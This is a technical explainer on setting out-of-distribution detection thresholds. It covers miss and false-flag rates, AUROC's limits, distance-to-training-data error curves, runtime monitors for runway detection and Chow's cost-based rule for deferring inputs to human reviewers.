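# Setting out-of-distribution thresholds from tolerable error or a labelling budget, and expanding the training set with flagged samples

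## What an out-of-distribution detector does and what its threshold decides

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that differ too much from its training data for its predictions to be reliable. An image classifier assigns one of its known labels to any picture it receives, often with high confidence, even when none of those labels fits. A detector running alongside it scores how unfamiliar each input is, and the system sends inputs that score above a threshold to human reviewers instead of acting on them automatically. The reviewers' labels can be added to the training data so that the next version of the model covers more of the inputs it receives. The threshold determines how many errors get through and how much work the reviewers have. The detector does not determine the threshold, so someone has to choose it.

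### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The same image can be in-distribution (ID) for one model and out-of-distribution (OOD) for another, depending on what each was trained on. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes a system trained on brain scans of healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. New scans of either group are ID. A scan of a patient with some other disease is OOD, and the classifier will mislabel it because the correct label is not among its options. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses a similar system trained on scans of healthy brains and brains with tumours, for which an Alzheimer's scan is OOD.

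A familiar object can also appear under new conditions. Suppose the hospital buys a different scanner that produces grainier images. The pixels have changed, but each patient still either has Alzheimer's disease or does not, so the classifier's labels still apply. Researchers call this a covariate shift, and the arrival of a new kind of object a semantic shift. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that compares some 40 detection methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count only semantic shifts as OOD, so the classifier should still recognise a blurry dog. When they added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of familiar objects to the ID test data, the task became a serious challenge for every current approach.

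An operator need not adopt that convention. If the classifier performs badly on grainy scans, the hospital may want them flagged. But the operator has to say which differences count, because the reviewers will label by that rule, and labelling is hard even with a clear rule. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 2,597 images from ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Earlier annotators had been unable to place these images in any class. Trained annotators, using reverse image search and machine-written descriptions, identified 655 as OOD, found that 962 belonged to one of the classes, and could not settle the other 980. The 2,597 images were the difficult cases out of 50,000, but a detector also sends its reviewers difficult cases.

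### The score and the threshold

Let S(x) be the unfamiliarity score of an input x, and λ the threshold. The detector flags x if S(x) > λ and accepts it otherwise. Some detectors give familiar inputs the higher score, but they follow the same rule once the sign of the score is reversed.

Most detectors use either a confidence score or a distance score. A confidence score is based on the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, with a lower probability indicating a less familiar input. A distance score measures how far the input lies from the training data, usually in the network's internal representation of images. Many detectors of both types work with an already trained classifier and don't require retraining it.

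Zhang and colleagues formally define a distribution as OOD if almost all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has almost none. The two kinds of input therefore hardly overlap, but their scores overlap because a score reduces a whole image to one number. A scan showing an unknown disease can get the same score as an odd-looking scan of a healthy brain. Any threshold within the overlap misclassifies some inputs, and moving it reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

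### Four outcomes and two error rates

| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **ID input** | The model acts on an input it was trained for | False flag: a person examines a familiar input |
| **OOD input** | Miss: the model acts on an input it has no label for | Catch: a person examines an unfamiliar input |

The *miss rate* is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts. The *false-flag rate* is the share of ID inputs that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false-flag rate and raises the miss rate. Because each rate is a share of its own group, neither changes when OOD inputs become more common, though the number of misses per day does. Neither rate includes the classifier's ordinary error, which is assigning the wrong label to an accepted ID input.

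Vishwakarma and colleagues consider misses the more serious error in safety-critical work. They argue that if there is doubt about a brain scan, it is better to pass it to an expert than to let the model diagnose a disease. This is hard to dispute as long as experts have time to review the scans.

Published error rates can mean different things because authors disagree on which class is "positive". In *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) count ID inputs as positive. A false positive is then an OOD input that the detector accepts, and the common measure FPR@95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the revised version, Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive. Taken literally, their FPR@95 is the false-flag rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs.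 In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found papers that use each convention and others that state neither. For one set of simulated scores in their paper, FPR@95 is 80% with ID inputs as positive and 46% with OOD inputs as positive.

### The 95% default

Before deployment, a team usually has plenty of ID data but few or no OOD examples, so teams commonly score a set of ID inputs and place the threshold above 95% of the scores (80% in some papers). The 95% setting fixes the false-flag rate at 5%. The calculation uses no OOD inputs, so the miss rate can take any value, and Yamada and colleagues describe it as uncontrolled. One remedy is to adjust the threshold with human labels during use.

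A running example, with invented numbers, shows what can happen under the default. A system receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 9,800 are ID and 200 are OOD, and its reviewers can handle 300. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for ID inputs and 1.4 for OOD inputs.

The 95% default puts the threshold at 1.645, the point below which 95% of a standard normal distribution lies. The system flags 5% of the ID inputs, about 490. The threshold is 0.245 standard deviations above the OOD mean, so about 40% of OOD scores exceed it. The system flags 81 of the 200 OOD inputs and misses 119, about 60%. The reviewers receive 571 inputs, nearly twice what they can handle.

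With the same threshold, a better detector would miss fewer OOD inputs but raise just as many false flags. If the OOD mean were 3.29 instead of 1.4, the detector would miss only 5% of OOD inputs. The 490 false flags would remain, because their number depends only on the number of ID inputs and the choice of 95%. Those flags alone exceed the reviewers' capacity.

### Miss rates on benchmarks

The example's 60% miss rate is realistic. Vishwakarma and colleagues cite miss rates of 60 to 96% at the 95% default from the OpenOOD benchmark, and Yamada and colleagues cite 32 to 91% from the same benchmark with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as the ID data. Both ranges are second-hand. The benchmark paper by Yang and colleagues reports only a threshold-free measure, and the error rates are in a separate spreadsheet. The 60 to 96% range cannot cover the whole benchmark, because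 CIFAR-10 is one of its ID datasets and the range cited for it starts at 32%.

Newer results are much lower, and they show how much the rate depends on the OOD inputs. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong image classifier, with ImageNet-1k as the ID data. For each of five of the OOD sets they used, the table gives the best value any of the 21 detectors achieved. AUROC, in the last column, measures how well a score ranks OOD inputs above ID inputs.

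| OOD test set | Lowest miss rate at the 95% default | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| Textures | 21.2% | 94.1% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

These figures make the detectors look better than they would in practice, since picking the best of 21 for each test set requires knowing in advance which OOD inputs will come. Some of the figures are also too pessimistic, because several older test sets contain stray images of ImageNet classes, and correctly accepting such an image is counted as a miss. On three sets whose makers or later annotators removed these images, the lowest miss rates were between 12 and 19%.

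The last row shows the new set, built from the 655 images that annotators had confirmed as OOD. For each of eight classifiers, even the best detector missed between 64 and 80% of these images. Models that match images to text did better when the researchers supplied names of plausible classes outside ImageNet, but all missed at least 51%. When given the true names of the OOD classes, the best of these models missed only 6%, so most of the difficulty, at least for these models, came from not knowing the OOD classes in advance.

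Two other recent papers report similar extremes with ImageNet as ID data. *TINS* (2026) gives an FPR@95 of 61.68% on SSB-hard, one of OpenOOD's difficult sets, and 0.21% on iNaturalist. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) gives 60.90% on NINCO and 18.17% on Textures. If ID is the positive class, as it is for Yang and colleagues, these figures are the shares of OOD samples that the detector misses.

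The spread persists when the detector and its threshold stay the same, so a low miss rate on one kind of OOD input is weak evidence about another kind. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a confidence-based detector, on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. It missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, 11.4% of those from LSUN and 50.9% of those from SVHN. A person would probably have guessed that SVHN was the easiest of the three, because its photographed house numbers look nothing like the birds and trucks of CIFAR-10. A second detector, SNGP, did miss fewer images from SVHN (5.0%) than from Tiny ImageNet (14.1%).

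### AUROC and the missing threshold

Most papers compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false-flag rate as the threshold varies, so the area is the average share caught over all false-flag rates from 0 to 100%. Equivalently, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input. An uninformative score gets 50%, and a perfect ranking gets 100%. AUROC is useful for comparing scores before choosing a threshold, and it does not depend on how common OOD inputs are.

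In the running example, the difference between an OOD score and an ID score is normal with mean 1.4 and variance 2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, Φ(1.4/√2), or about 84%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The 95% default threshold misses 60% of OOD inputs, even though this AUROC is good by the field's usual standards. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of OOD inputs, −0.245, would also flag about 5,850 ID inputs a day, some twenty times what the reviewers can handle. With 300 reviews a day, the false-flag rate cannot go much above 3%, so nearly all of the false-flag rates over which AUROC averages are too high for this system to use.

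Humblot-Renaux and colleagues make the general case against relying on AUROC. They simulated three detectors with the same AUROC, 84.68%, but miss rates of 46, 54 and 80% at the 95% default. The ImageNet results above show a similar mismatch in real detectors. The best AUROC is slightly higher on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on IN1k-OOD, but the lowest miss rate is also higher, by 17 percentage points.

Their second complaint is that AUROC does not measure how far apart the ID and OOD scores are. A perfect AUROC guarantees only that at least one threshold makes no errors on the test data. The scores may lie so close to that threshold that misplacing it slightly, or testing on a slightly different batch of inputs, causes many errors. They also object that benchmarks treat each pairing of ID and OOD data as a separate problem, often with its own threshold, whereas a deployed system needs one threshold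 for all its inputs.

As a complement, they propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which is the average of the areas under the two error-rate curves when each is plotted against the threshold on a score scaled from 0 to 1. Lower is better, so AUTC favours detectors whose error rates stay low over a wide range of thresholds. They acknowledge a weakness, which is that stretching or compressing the scale of the score changes AUTC even though the order of the inputs, and therefore every possible division into flagged and accepted, stays the same. AUTC also gives misses and false flags equal weight unless the user changes the weights. It may help in judging how precisely the threshold has to be set, but it does not determine which threshold to use.

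The same gap appears outside image classification. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on faults introduced into a simulated lunar lander. When an engine control stuck, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.919, but catching 95% of the faulty time steps meant flagging 51% of the normal ones. The detector with the best average AUROC over all nine faults, 0.874, used the highest score seen on held-out normal data as its threshold. It took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, counting episodes with no alarm as 334 steps, the number that remained after the fault began. A detector with an average AUROC of 0.839 and a less strict threshold took 49. This was one simulated task with twenty episodes per fault, so the ranking of the detectors may not carry over to other systems. But the delay came from the threshold, which AUROC does not take into account.

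Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both error rates at one stated threshold. They recommend setting this threshold without the OOD data used for the final test and keeping it the same for every OOD set.

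## Distance from the training data as a predictor of error

If a model's mistakes grow with the unfamiliarity score, an operator can set the threshold at the score where they become too large. Philipsen and Moeslund (2020), in *Prediction Confidence from Neighbors*, proposed this for a robot that cuts meat in slaughterhouses. Their score is the distance from a new input to the most similar training sample. They suggest basing the threshold on how severe an error is acceptable in a critical production environment, and on how much human involvement is practical in a less critical one or when introducing a new system. The paper's one experiment supports the error-based rule less well than it first appears to.

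### The cutting robot and its detector

Carcasses differ in shape, and Aalborg University's project page *Applications of Vision and Robotics in Meat Production* describes this biological variation as the central problem of slaughterhouse automation. In *Cutting Pose Prediction from Point Clouds* (2020), Philipsen and Moeslund built a neural network that predicts the position and angle of the cutting plane from a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions that records the shape of the meat. They trained it on cuts that people had demonstrated in virtual reality. In a live trial, an expert rated 8 of 11 cuts as acceptable. Bad cuts cost money and disrupt production, so the operator needs to know which predictions not to act on.

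The detector starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each point cloud to a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the cloud from them. The numbers give the sample's position in a latent space, where similar shapes should lie close together. Philipsen and Moeslund measured the distance from each new sample to the nearest training sample in this space and plotted the autoencoder's error against that distance. The error rose with distance, in what they call a clear trend, and they concluded that a threshold on distance can identify OOD samples.

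If a network did well on a training sample, it will probably do well on a new sample that produces nearly the same internal activity. Similarly, a doctor might consult images of similar, confirmed cases before making a diagnosis. The argument assumes that the network's behaviour changes smoothly as the input changes, at least over short distances.

A pair of plots shows the training set growing over two batches of new samples. The plots sort the samples into four groups:

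| Group | Does the robot act on the prediction? | Does the sample join the training set? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | (already labelled) | Already in it |
| New, but too familiar to add | Yes | No |
| New, and novel enough to add | Yes | Yes |
| New, and beyond the confidence threshold | No | Yes |

The text mentions a single threshold, chosen to fit a labelling budget, but this sorting requires two. Samples above the lower threshold are worth adding to the training set, while those below it would improve the model little. The robot should not rely on its own predictions above the higher threshold. The system accepts samples between the two, but a person still labels them, so a labelling budget that covers only flagged samples will be too small.

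### What the experiment leaves open

The error in the plot is reconstruction loss, which measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the point cloud, not how far the cut lands from the right place. An oddly shaped flap of meat far from the cut could raise the reconstruction loss without making the carcass harder to cut. Philipsen and Moeslund point out that any other measurable error could replace reconstruction loss, but they don't plot one.

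Unlike cutting error, reconstruction loss also needs no label, because the correct output is the input itself. A system can compute it directly for every new sample, so it doesn't need to predict it from distance. Many detectors use reconstruction loss as their unfamiliarity score, so the plot may show only that two measures of unfamiliarity agree.

Other gaps make the result hard to reuse. The abstract describes distance and error as correlated, but the paper gives no correlation coefficient or threshold. It reduces the latent space to two dimensions for its plots and does not make clear whether it measures distance before or after doing so. It also reports that the new samples were distributed very much like the training samples, so the trend is based on few distant inputs.

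The paper offers no guarantee, and its authors consider guarantees about unseen samples practically impossible. It also does not report the error after retraining on the added samples. The cutting-pose paper reports that the average position error fell from 1.5 cm to 0.8 cm, but its authors had both added training data and improved the network, so the effect of the data alone is unknown.

### Reading a threshold off an error-distance plot

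If the plot's vertical axis shows the right kind of error, the operator can easily set a threshold from it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the operator has a calibration set of 1,000 scans, and a person has demonstrated the correct cut on each, so the robot's cutting error is known in centimetres. A cut may be at most 2 cm off, and at any distance the system accepts, no more than 5% of cuts may exceed this limit. The operator sorts the scans into bins by distance and looks at the errors in each bin.

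| Distance to nearest training sample | Scans | Mean error (cm) | 95th percentile of error (cm) | Cuts more than 2 cm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 400 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 300 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 6 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 160 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 7 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 90 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 18 |
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 35 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 14 |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | 15 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 9 |

The 95th percentile of error first exceeds 2 cm in the bin that starts at a distance of 1.5 from the training data, so the threshold is 1.5. The system flags 140 of the 1,000 scans. Of the 860 it accepts, 15 lead to a cut more than 2 cm off.

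The mean error stays below 2 cm until a distance of 2.5. A threshold there would flag only 15 scans, but 32 of the 125 additional cuts the robot would make would be more than 2 cm off. A tolerance for single errors calls for a high quantile because a mean of 1.9 cm can come from many accurate cuts and a few very inaccurate ones.

A few errors can change the result where data are scarce. If two more cuts between 1.0 and 1.5 had exceeded the tolerance, the share of failures in that bin would have passed 5%, the threshold would have dropped to 1.0, and the number of flagged scans would have risen from 140 to 300. The last bin holds only 15 scans, so its 95th percentile is essentially the largest error observed there. There are no data beyond a distance of 3.0, so the only defensible policy there is to flag every scan.

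### The area of applicability

Ecologists have worked out the same idea in more detail. They often have field measurements, such as counts of plant species, from a few hundred places and want to map a whole continent. A model learns to predict the measurement from temperature, rainfall and other variables known everywhere, then fills in the map. Some parts of the map have climates unlike any in the training data. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) defines the *area of applicability* as the part of the map where conditions are similar to those in the training data and the model's estimated error should therefore hold.

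Their score is a dissimilarity index. They first put all input variables on a common scale by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then multiply each variable by its importance w in the trained model, so that a difference in a variable the model hardly uses adds little to the distance. The distance between two points a and b is

d(a, b) = √( Σⱼ wⱼ² (aⱼ − bⱼ)² ).

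The index of a new point is its distance to the nearest training point, divided by the average distance between all pairs of training points. A value of 0 means the new point matches a training point exactly. A value above 1 means its distance to the nearest training point is greater than the average distance between training points.

The threshold comes from cross-validation, which splits the training data into folds and tests a model on each fold after training it on the others. Meyer and Pebesma compute the index of every training point relative to the nearest point in a different fold. They remove outliers (values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile) and take the largest remaining value as the threshold. The 2020 preprint of *Predicting into unknown space?* used the 95th percentile instead, because over 972 simulated mapping tasks the true error inside the resulting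 area was on average almost equal to the cross-validation error.

Either version of the area of applicability marks where the usual error applies, however large that error is. In one simulated example with 50 training points, cross-validation predicted a root mean square error (RMSE, an average that gives extra weight to large errors) of 0.08 on a quantity that ranged from 0 to 1. The actual RMSE was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. If a user had needed an error lower than 0.08, the area would not have shown where the model could achieve it.

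For users who have their own error tolerance, Meyer and Pebesma add an error-distance curve. They move a window of ten points along the dissimilarity index, compute the RMSE in each window, and fit a curve that can only rise. The user reads off the index at which the curve reaches the acceptable error. To get data at larger distances, they repeat the cross-validation ten times with folds made of clusters of similar points, so that the model must predict for conditions it did not train on. In an example with 500 training points, this moved the upper end of the curve from an index of 0.50 to 0.79. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes software that carries out these steps.

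In the 500-point example, the curve fitted the windowed errors closely, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.82. Across the 972 simulations, the estimates had an average R² of only 0.21 against the true errors of predictions within the area of applicability. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because averaging over ten points removes much of the scatter. Still, 0.21 is low for simulations in which the input variables fully determined the outcome, and Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relationship where the inputs predict the outcome less well. This low R² is another reason to read the threshold from a high quantile, since their curve is also built from averages.

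Their work also shows how much the choice of calibration data matters. The 500 training points lay in 50 clusters. With random folds, nearly every test point had close neighbours from its own cluster in the training data, and the RMSE was 0.019. Holding out whole clusters gave 0.036. Each estimate was roughly right for the area it implied, since the true error was 0.022 in the small area supported by random folds and 0.046 in the much larger area supported by whole-cluster folds. On real counts of plant species in South America, Meyer and colleagues obtained an RMSE of 24 species with random folds and 33 with folds chosen to match the distances at which the model would predict on the map. A slaughterhouse that drew its calibration scans at random from the same few days as its training scans would probably make the same mistake, and its curve would cover only short distances.

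### Near but wrong, far but right

A sample can lie close to the training data and still produce a large error, for example when the correct answer changes. If a customer asks for the cut 3 cm further to the left, every cut will be 3 cm off, even though the carcasses look the same as before and their distances are just as small. Philipsen and Moeslund give changing conditions as a reason for their method, but it measures distance between inputs, so it can detect only changes in the inputs. Detecting the new specification requires new labels on accepted samples.

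The features may also leave out the difference that matters. An autoencoder that compresses carcass data to a short list of numbers may drop a small bone fragment that should have changed where the cut was made. In ecology, the missing feature may be a variable nobody measured, such as grazing. Meyer and Pebesma therefore call the area of applicability a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee.

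A third problem is that the distance to the nearest training sample is the same whether that sample is isolated or has many others near it. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, therefore count the training points within the threshold distance of a new point. They simulated two mapping tasks with 100 training points each and compared the error estimated from each measure with the true error.

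| Placement of training points | R² using distance to the nearest point | R² using number of nearby points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Clustered | 0.40 | 0.71 |

In a real map of plant species in South America, the western Amazon had small distances but few nearby training points, so the distance alone made the predictions there look better supported than they were. However, in parts of the clustered simulation, using the number of nearby training points led to estimates far above the true error. Schumacher and colleagues also note that a single training point can be enough where the answer varies little and the data contain little noise. Two simulated tasks are weak evidence for a general ranking of the two measures, but counting neighbours takes little extra computation once the distances are available, and an operator can compare both measures on the same calibration set.

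A model can also handle a distant sample well. An unusually large carcass, for example, may be far from everything in the training set even though the same landmarks determine where to cut. Meyer and Pebesma illustrate this with a one-variable model in which the distance increases steadily beyond the last training point but the error does not increase as fast. They would still exclude such predictions, because without data nobody can tell beforehand that they will be accurate. That is reasonable for a critical system, though a reviewer has to spend time on each correct prediction it withholds.

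### Unfamiliar versus wrong in runway detection

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured how often unfamiliar inputs are also the ones a model gets wrong. Their model finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted the model as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or placed its outline too inaccurately.

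Their OOD monitor flags an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, the variety of pixel values) or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training set. It does not use nearest-neighbour distance. The researchers ran it on the normal test images and on copies they had degraded in various ways. Each figure in the table is a percentage of all images in its row.

| Test images | Model wrong | Flagged, model wrong | Flagged, model right | Accepted, model wrong |
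|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 16.1 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 32.7 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 1.2 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 0.0 |

The monitor flagged 19.1% of the normal images, and the model was wrong on about 21% of those. The model was wrong on 20% of all the normal images, so flagging the same number at random would have caught almost as many errors. With medium frosted blur, the monitor did worse than chance, since the model was wrong on 31% of the flagged images and 39% overall. The blur nearly doubled the model's errors, but most of the blurred images stayed within the normal range on all four properties.

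Heavy fog had the reverse effect. The monitor flagged 95% of the foggy images as unfamiliar, but the model was right on 70% of the flagged images. Unfamiliar images and wrong predictions largely coincided only under heavy noise. Dario and colleagues consider the false alarms in fog acceptable because such conditions are rare, but that argument doesn't hold at an airport with regular fog.

Four simple image properties are a crude measure, and distance in a learned latent space might track errors better. Dario and colleagues also tested a monitor that examines the runway model's internal features and flags detections unlike those it got right in training. On normal images this monitor was more selective, and the model was wrong on 38% of the images it flagged. Under heavy noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of all images, but the errors the monitor caught made up only 4.7% of all images. Combining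 both monitors with a third, which checks that the aircraft is within its planned approach, left errors on 10.5% of normal images and rejected 31.1% that the model had got right. The researchers consider this level of availability not yet good enough for safety-critical use.

They distinguish inputs that are OOD from inputs that the model gets wrong, a distinction that much of the literature blurs. They call the second kind *out-of-model-scope*, a term from Guérin and colleagues, whether or not the input is also OOD. They would reserve the name OOD monitor for methods that use only the input. They class nearest-neighbour detectors that measure distance in the model's own features, including one that Sun and colleagues published in 2022, as monitors of model scope. Researchers should test such detectors, they say, by whether they predict the model's errors. Philipsen and Moeslund wanted a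 detector of that kind, but their experiment measured familiarity to an autoencoder and never compared it with the cutting error.

The distinction between an OOD sample and an error hardly matters for some systems. The brain-scan classifier has no correct label for an unknown disease, so it mislabels every such scan that the OOD detector misses. When the scanner changes, or when the output is a position instead of a class, the model may be right on an unfamiliar input and wrong on a familiar one. An operator who wants to limit errors in such a system has to record how wrong the model was on each calibration sample, because a threshold based only on whether each sample was OOD would be set for detecting OOD samples rather than limiting errors.

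## From the severity of an error to a threshold

To set a threshold from the model's errors on a calibration set, someone must first decide which errors are acceptable. This tolerance can be a limit on the largest single error, on the rate of errors among accepted inputs, or on the expected harm, which is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause. These limits can give different thresholds on the same data.

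### Three meanings of acceptable error

Suppose three people at the slaughterhouse look at the 1,000 invented calibration scans. The engineer knows that a cut more than 3 cm off can break the blade on a bone, so she wants no automatic cut to be that far off. The production manager calls a cut bad if it is more than 2 cm off, and he tolerates 5% of the robot's cuts being bad. The accountant estimates that a bad cut wastes €20 of meat and that having a worker position a cut by hand costs €6.

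| Distance to nearest training sample | Scans | Largest error (cm) | Bad cuts | Bad cuts among all scans up to this distance | Expected loss per automatic cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 400 | 2.3 | 2 | 0.5% | €0.10 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 300 | 2.8 | 6 | 1.1% | €0.40 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 160 | 3.4 | 7 | 1.7% | €0.88 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 90 | 4.4 | 18 | 3.5% | €4.00 |
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 35 | 4.9 | 14 | 4.8% | €8.00 |
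| 2.5 to 3.0 | 15 | 5.5 | 9 | 5.6% | €12.00 |

The engineer needs a threshold of 1.0, because errors above 3 cm appear in the next bin. The manager can set the threshold as high as 2.5. The accountant sets it at 2.0, because beyond that distance an automatic cut loses more on average than the worker costs. These thresholds flag 300, 15 and 50 scans respectively. If the manager applied his 5% limit separately at each distance, he would get the earlier threshold of 1.5.

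The engineer's limit is the strictest and the hardest to guarantee. None of the 700 scans nearest the training data had an error above 3 cm, but no finite sample can rule out such an error in the next scan. The manager's limit ignores how large the error in a bad cut is. It also lets accurate cuts offset inaccurate ones, so the system may accept a bin in which 14 of 35 cuts are bad because the 700 nearest scans contain only 8 bad cuts.

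Classifiers have the same problem with pooled rates. Rava and Gang (2026) point out in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* that the error rate over all decisions can be small while the rate within a class that contributes few decisions is large. In the running example of 10,000 inputs a day, the 95% default accepts 9,429 inputs, of which 119 (1.3%) are OOD. Those 119 are 60% of the OOD inputs the system received.

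One remedy is to set a separate limit for each serious kind of error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes this for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Under these "non-compensatory" limits, a system fails if it has too many wrong amounts or lost minus signs, however well it reads everything else. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper does not test it.

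### Chow's rule

The accountant compared the cost of two actions and chose the cheaper one. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the general theory of when a classifier should decline to answer, and the resulting rule is called Chow's rule.

Let r(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on input x. If the system accepts x, the expected cost is r(x) times the cost of an error. If it sends x to a person who is always right, the cost is that of one review. Review is therefore the cheaper action when

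r(x) × cost of an error > cost of a review,

or equivalently when r(x) is greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. The total cost is a sum over inputs, and the decision on one input does not change the cost of any other, so choosing the cheaper action each time gives the lowest total. The argument assumes that there are enough reviewers for every case the rule selects.

For the accountant, the ratio is 6/20, so a worker should position the cut whenever the robot's chance of a bad cut is above 30%. In a similar case from *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), an answer has a 30% chance of being faulty. Under the paper's rule, the answer goes to a reviewer if a review costs 20% of the loss from releasing a faulty answer, but is released if a review costs 40% of that loss.

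Chow's rule requires an error probability, but a detector outputs an unfamiliarity score. The operator can convert the score to an error probability by measuring how often the model is wrong at each score. If errors become more frequent as the score rises, a single threshold on the score implements the rule. No threshold on the score can implement it otherwise, as with the runway monitor in frosted blur. The estimated probabilities must also be accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when they contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

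The rule also works in reverse. Any threshold implies how much an error costs relative to a review, so a team that adopts the default accepts a cost ratio without discussing it. In the running example, the 95% default is a threshold of 1.645, and about 7% of the inputs with exactly that score are OOD. If the model misjudges half of the OOD inputs it accepts, and we ignore its ordinary errors, an input at the threshold has about a 3.6% chance of causing an error. The default is then the right choice only if an error costs about 28 times as much as a review.

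### Unequal errors and fallible reviewers

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a case in which one kind of error is much worse than the other. Water above 18°C can harm migrating salmon. The paper's classifier uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River at The Dalles is above that temperature on a given day. It was right on 92.7% of 1,208 test days. The paper sets the penalty at 100 for missing a hot day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. These penalties are illustrative, and the reviewers are simulated.

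When the classifier calls a day safe, the only possible error is a missed hot day, so the threshold for review is an error probability of 1/100, or 1%. When it calls a day hot, the only possible error is a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/3, or about 33%. A reviewer therefore checks a day called safe with a 2% chance of error, but not a day called hot with a 30% chance of error.

The researchers compared several policies, at first with reviewers who are always right.

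| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule, using the classifier's own probabilities | 31.0% | 0.416 |
| Learned estimator of the classifier's errors | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Cost-sensitive automatic threshold | None | 0.596 |
| Better of two hand-made rules | 55.1% | 0.814 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.000 |

The learned estimator is a second model that predicts when the classifier will be wrong, using six kinds of signal, including the classifier's confidence and the distance from the training data. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but it cost more, mostly because of extra reviews. To apply the 0.01 threshold, it had to distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%, but it was trained on only 1,195 days, and the classifier was wrong on about 8% of them.

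These differences amount to very few mistakes. One missed hot day adds about 0.08 to the daily cost over the test period, so the gap between Chow's rule and the learned estimator is smaller than the effect of two missed hot days. When Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 other classifiers, the learned estimator beat Chow's rule on six. They advise using Chow's rule when the classifier's probabilities are accurate, and adopting a learned estimator only after it has lowered costs on later data.

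The automatic threshold ranked third but deserves more attention than that. It needs no reviewers and only lowers the probability at which the classifier calls a day hot. By the study's figures, the same classifier with its usual 50% cut-off would incur a loss of about 2.6 a day, so lowering the cut-off achieved most of the reduction. A plant or hospital with few reviewers could start with this change, although it would not help with a disease missing from the classifier's labels.

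Real reviewers make mistakes, and a mistaken review has the same consequences as a mistaken prediction. If a reviewer is right with probability a, and the day is hot with probability p, the expected cost of a review becomes

1 + (1 − a) × (100p + 3(1 − p)).

The second term affects the two kinds of day very differently. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, the threshold for days called safe rises only from 0.01 to about 0.014. For days called hot, review is no longer worthwhile, because correcting a false alarm saves 3, wrongly clearing a hot day costs 100, and the day probably is hot. Even 99% accuracy is slightly too low to make review worthwhile. This result depends on the study's assumption that reviewers err equally often on hot and safe days, which may not be true of real reviewers.

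Yu and colleagues also give a simpler test that counts all errors equally. Reviews raise the share of correct decisions only if the reviewers are more accurate than the model *on the cases they receive*. For the days the learned estimator selected, the break-even accuracy was 93.05%. In simulation, reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%.

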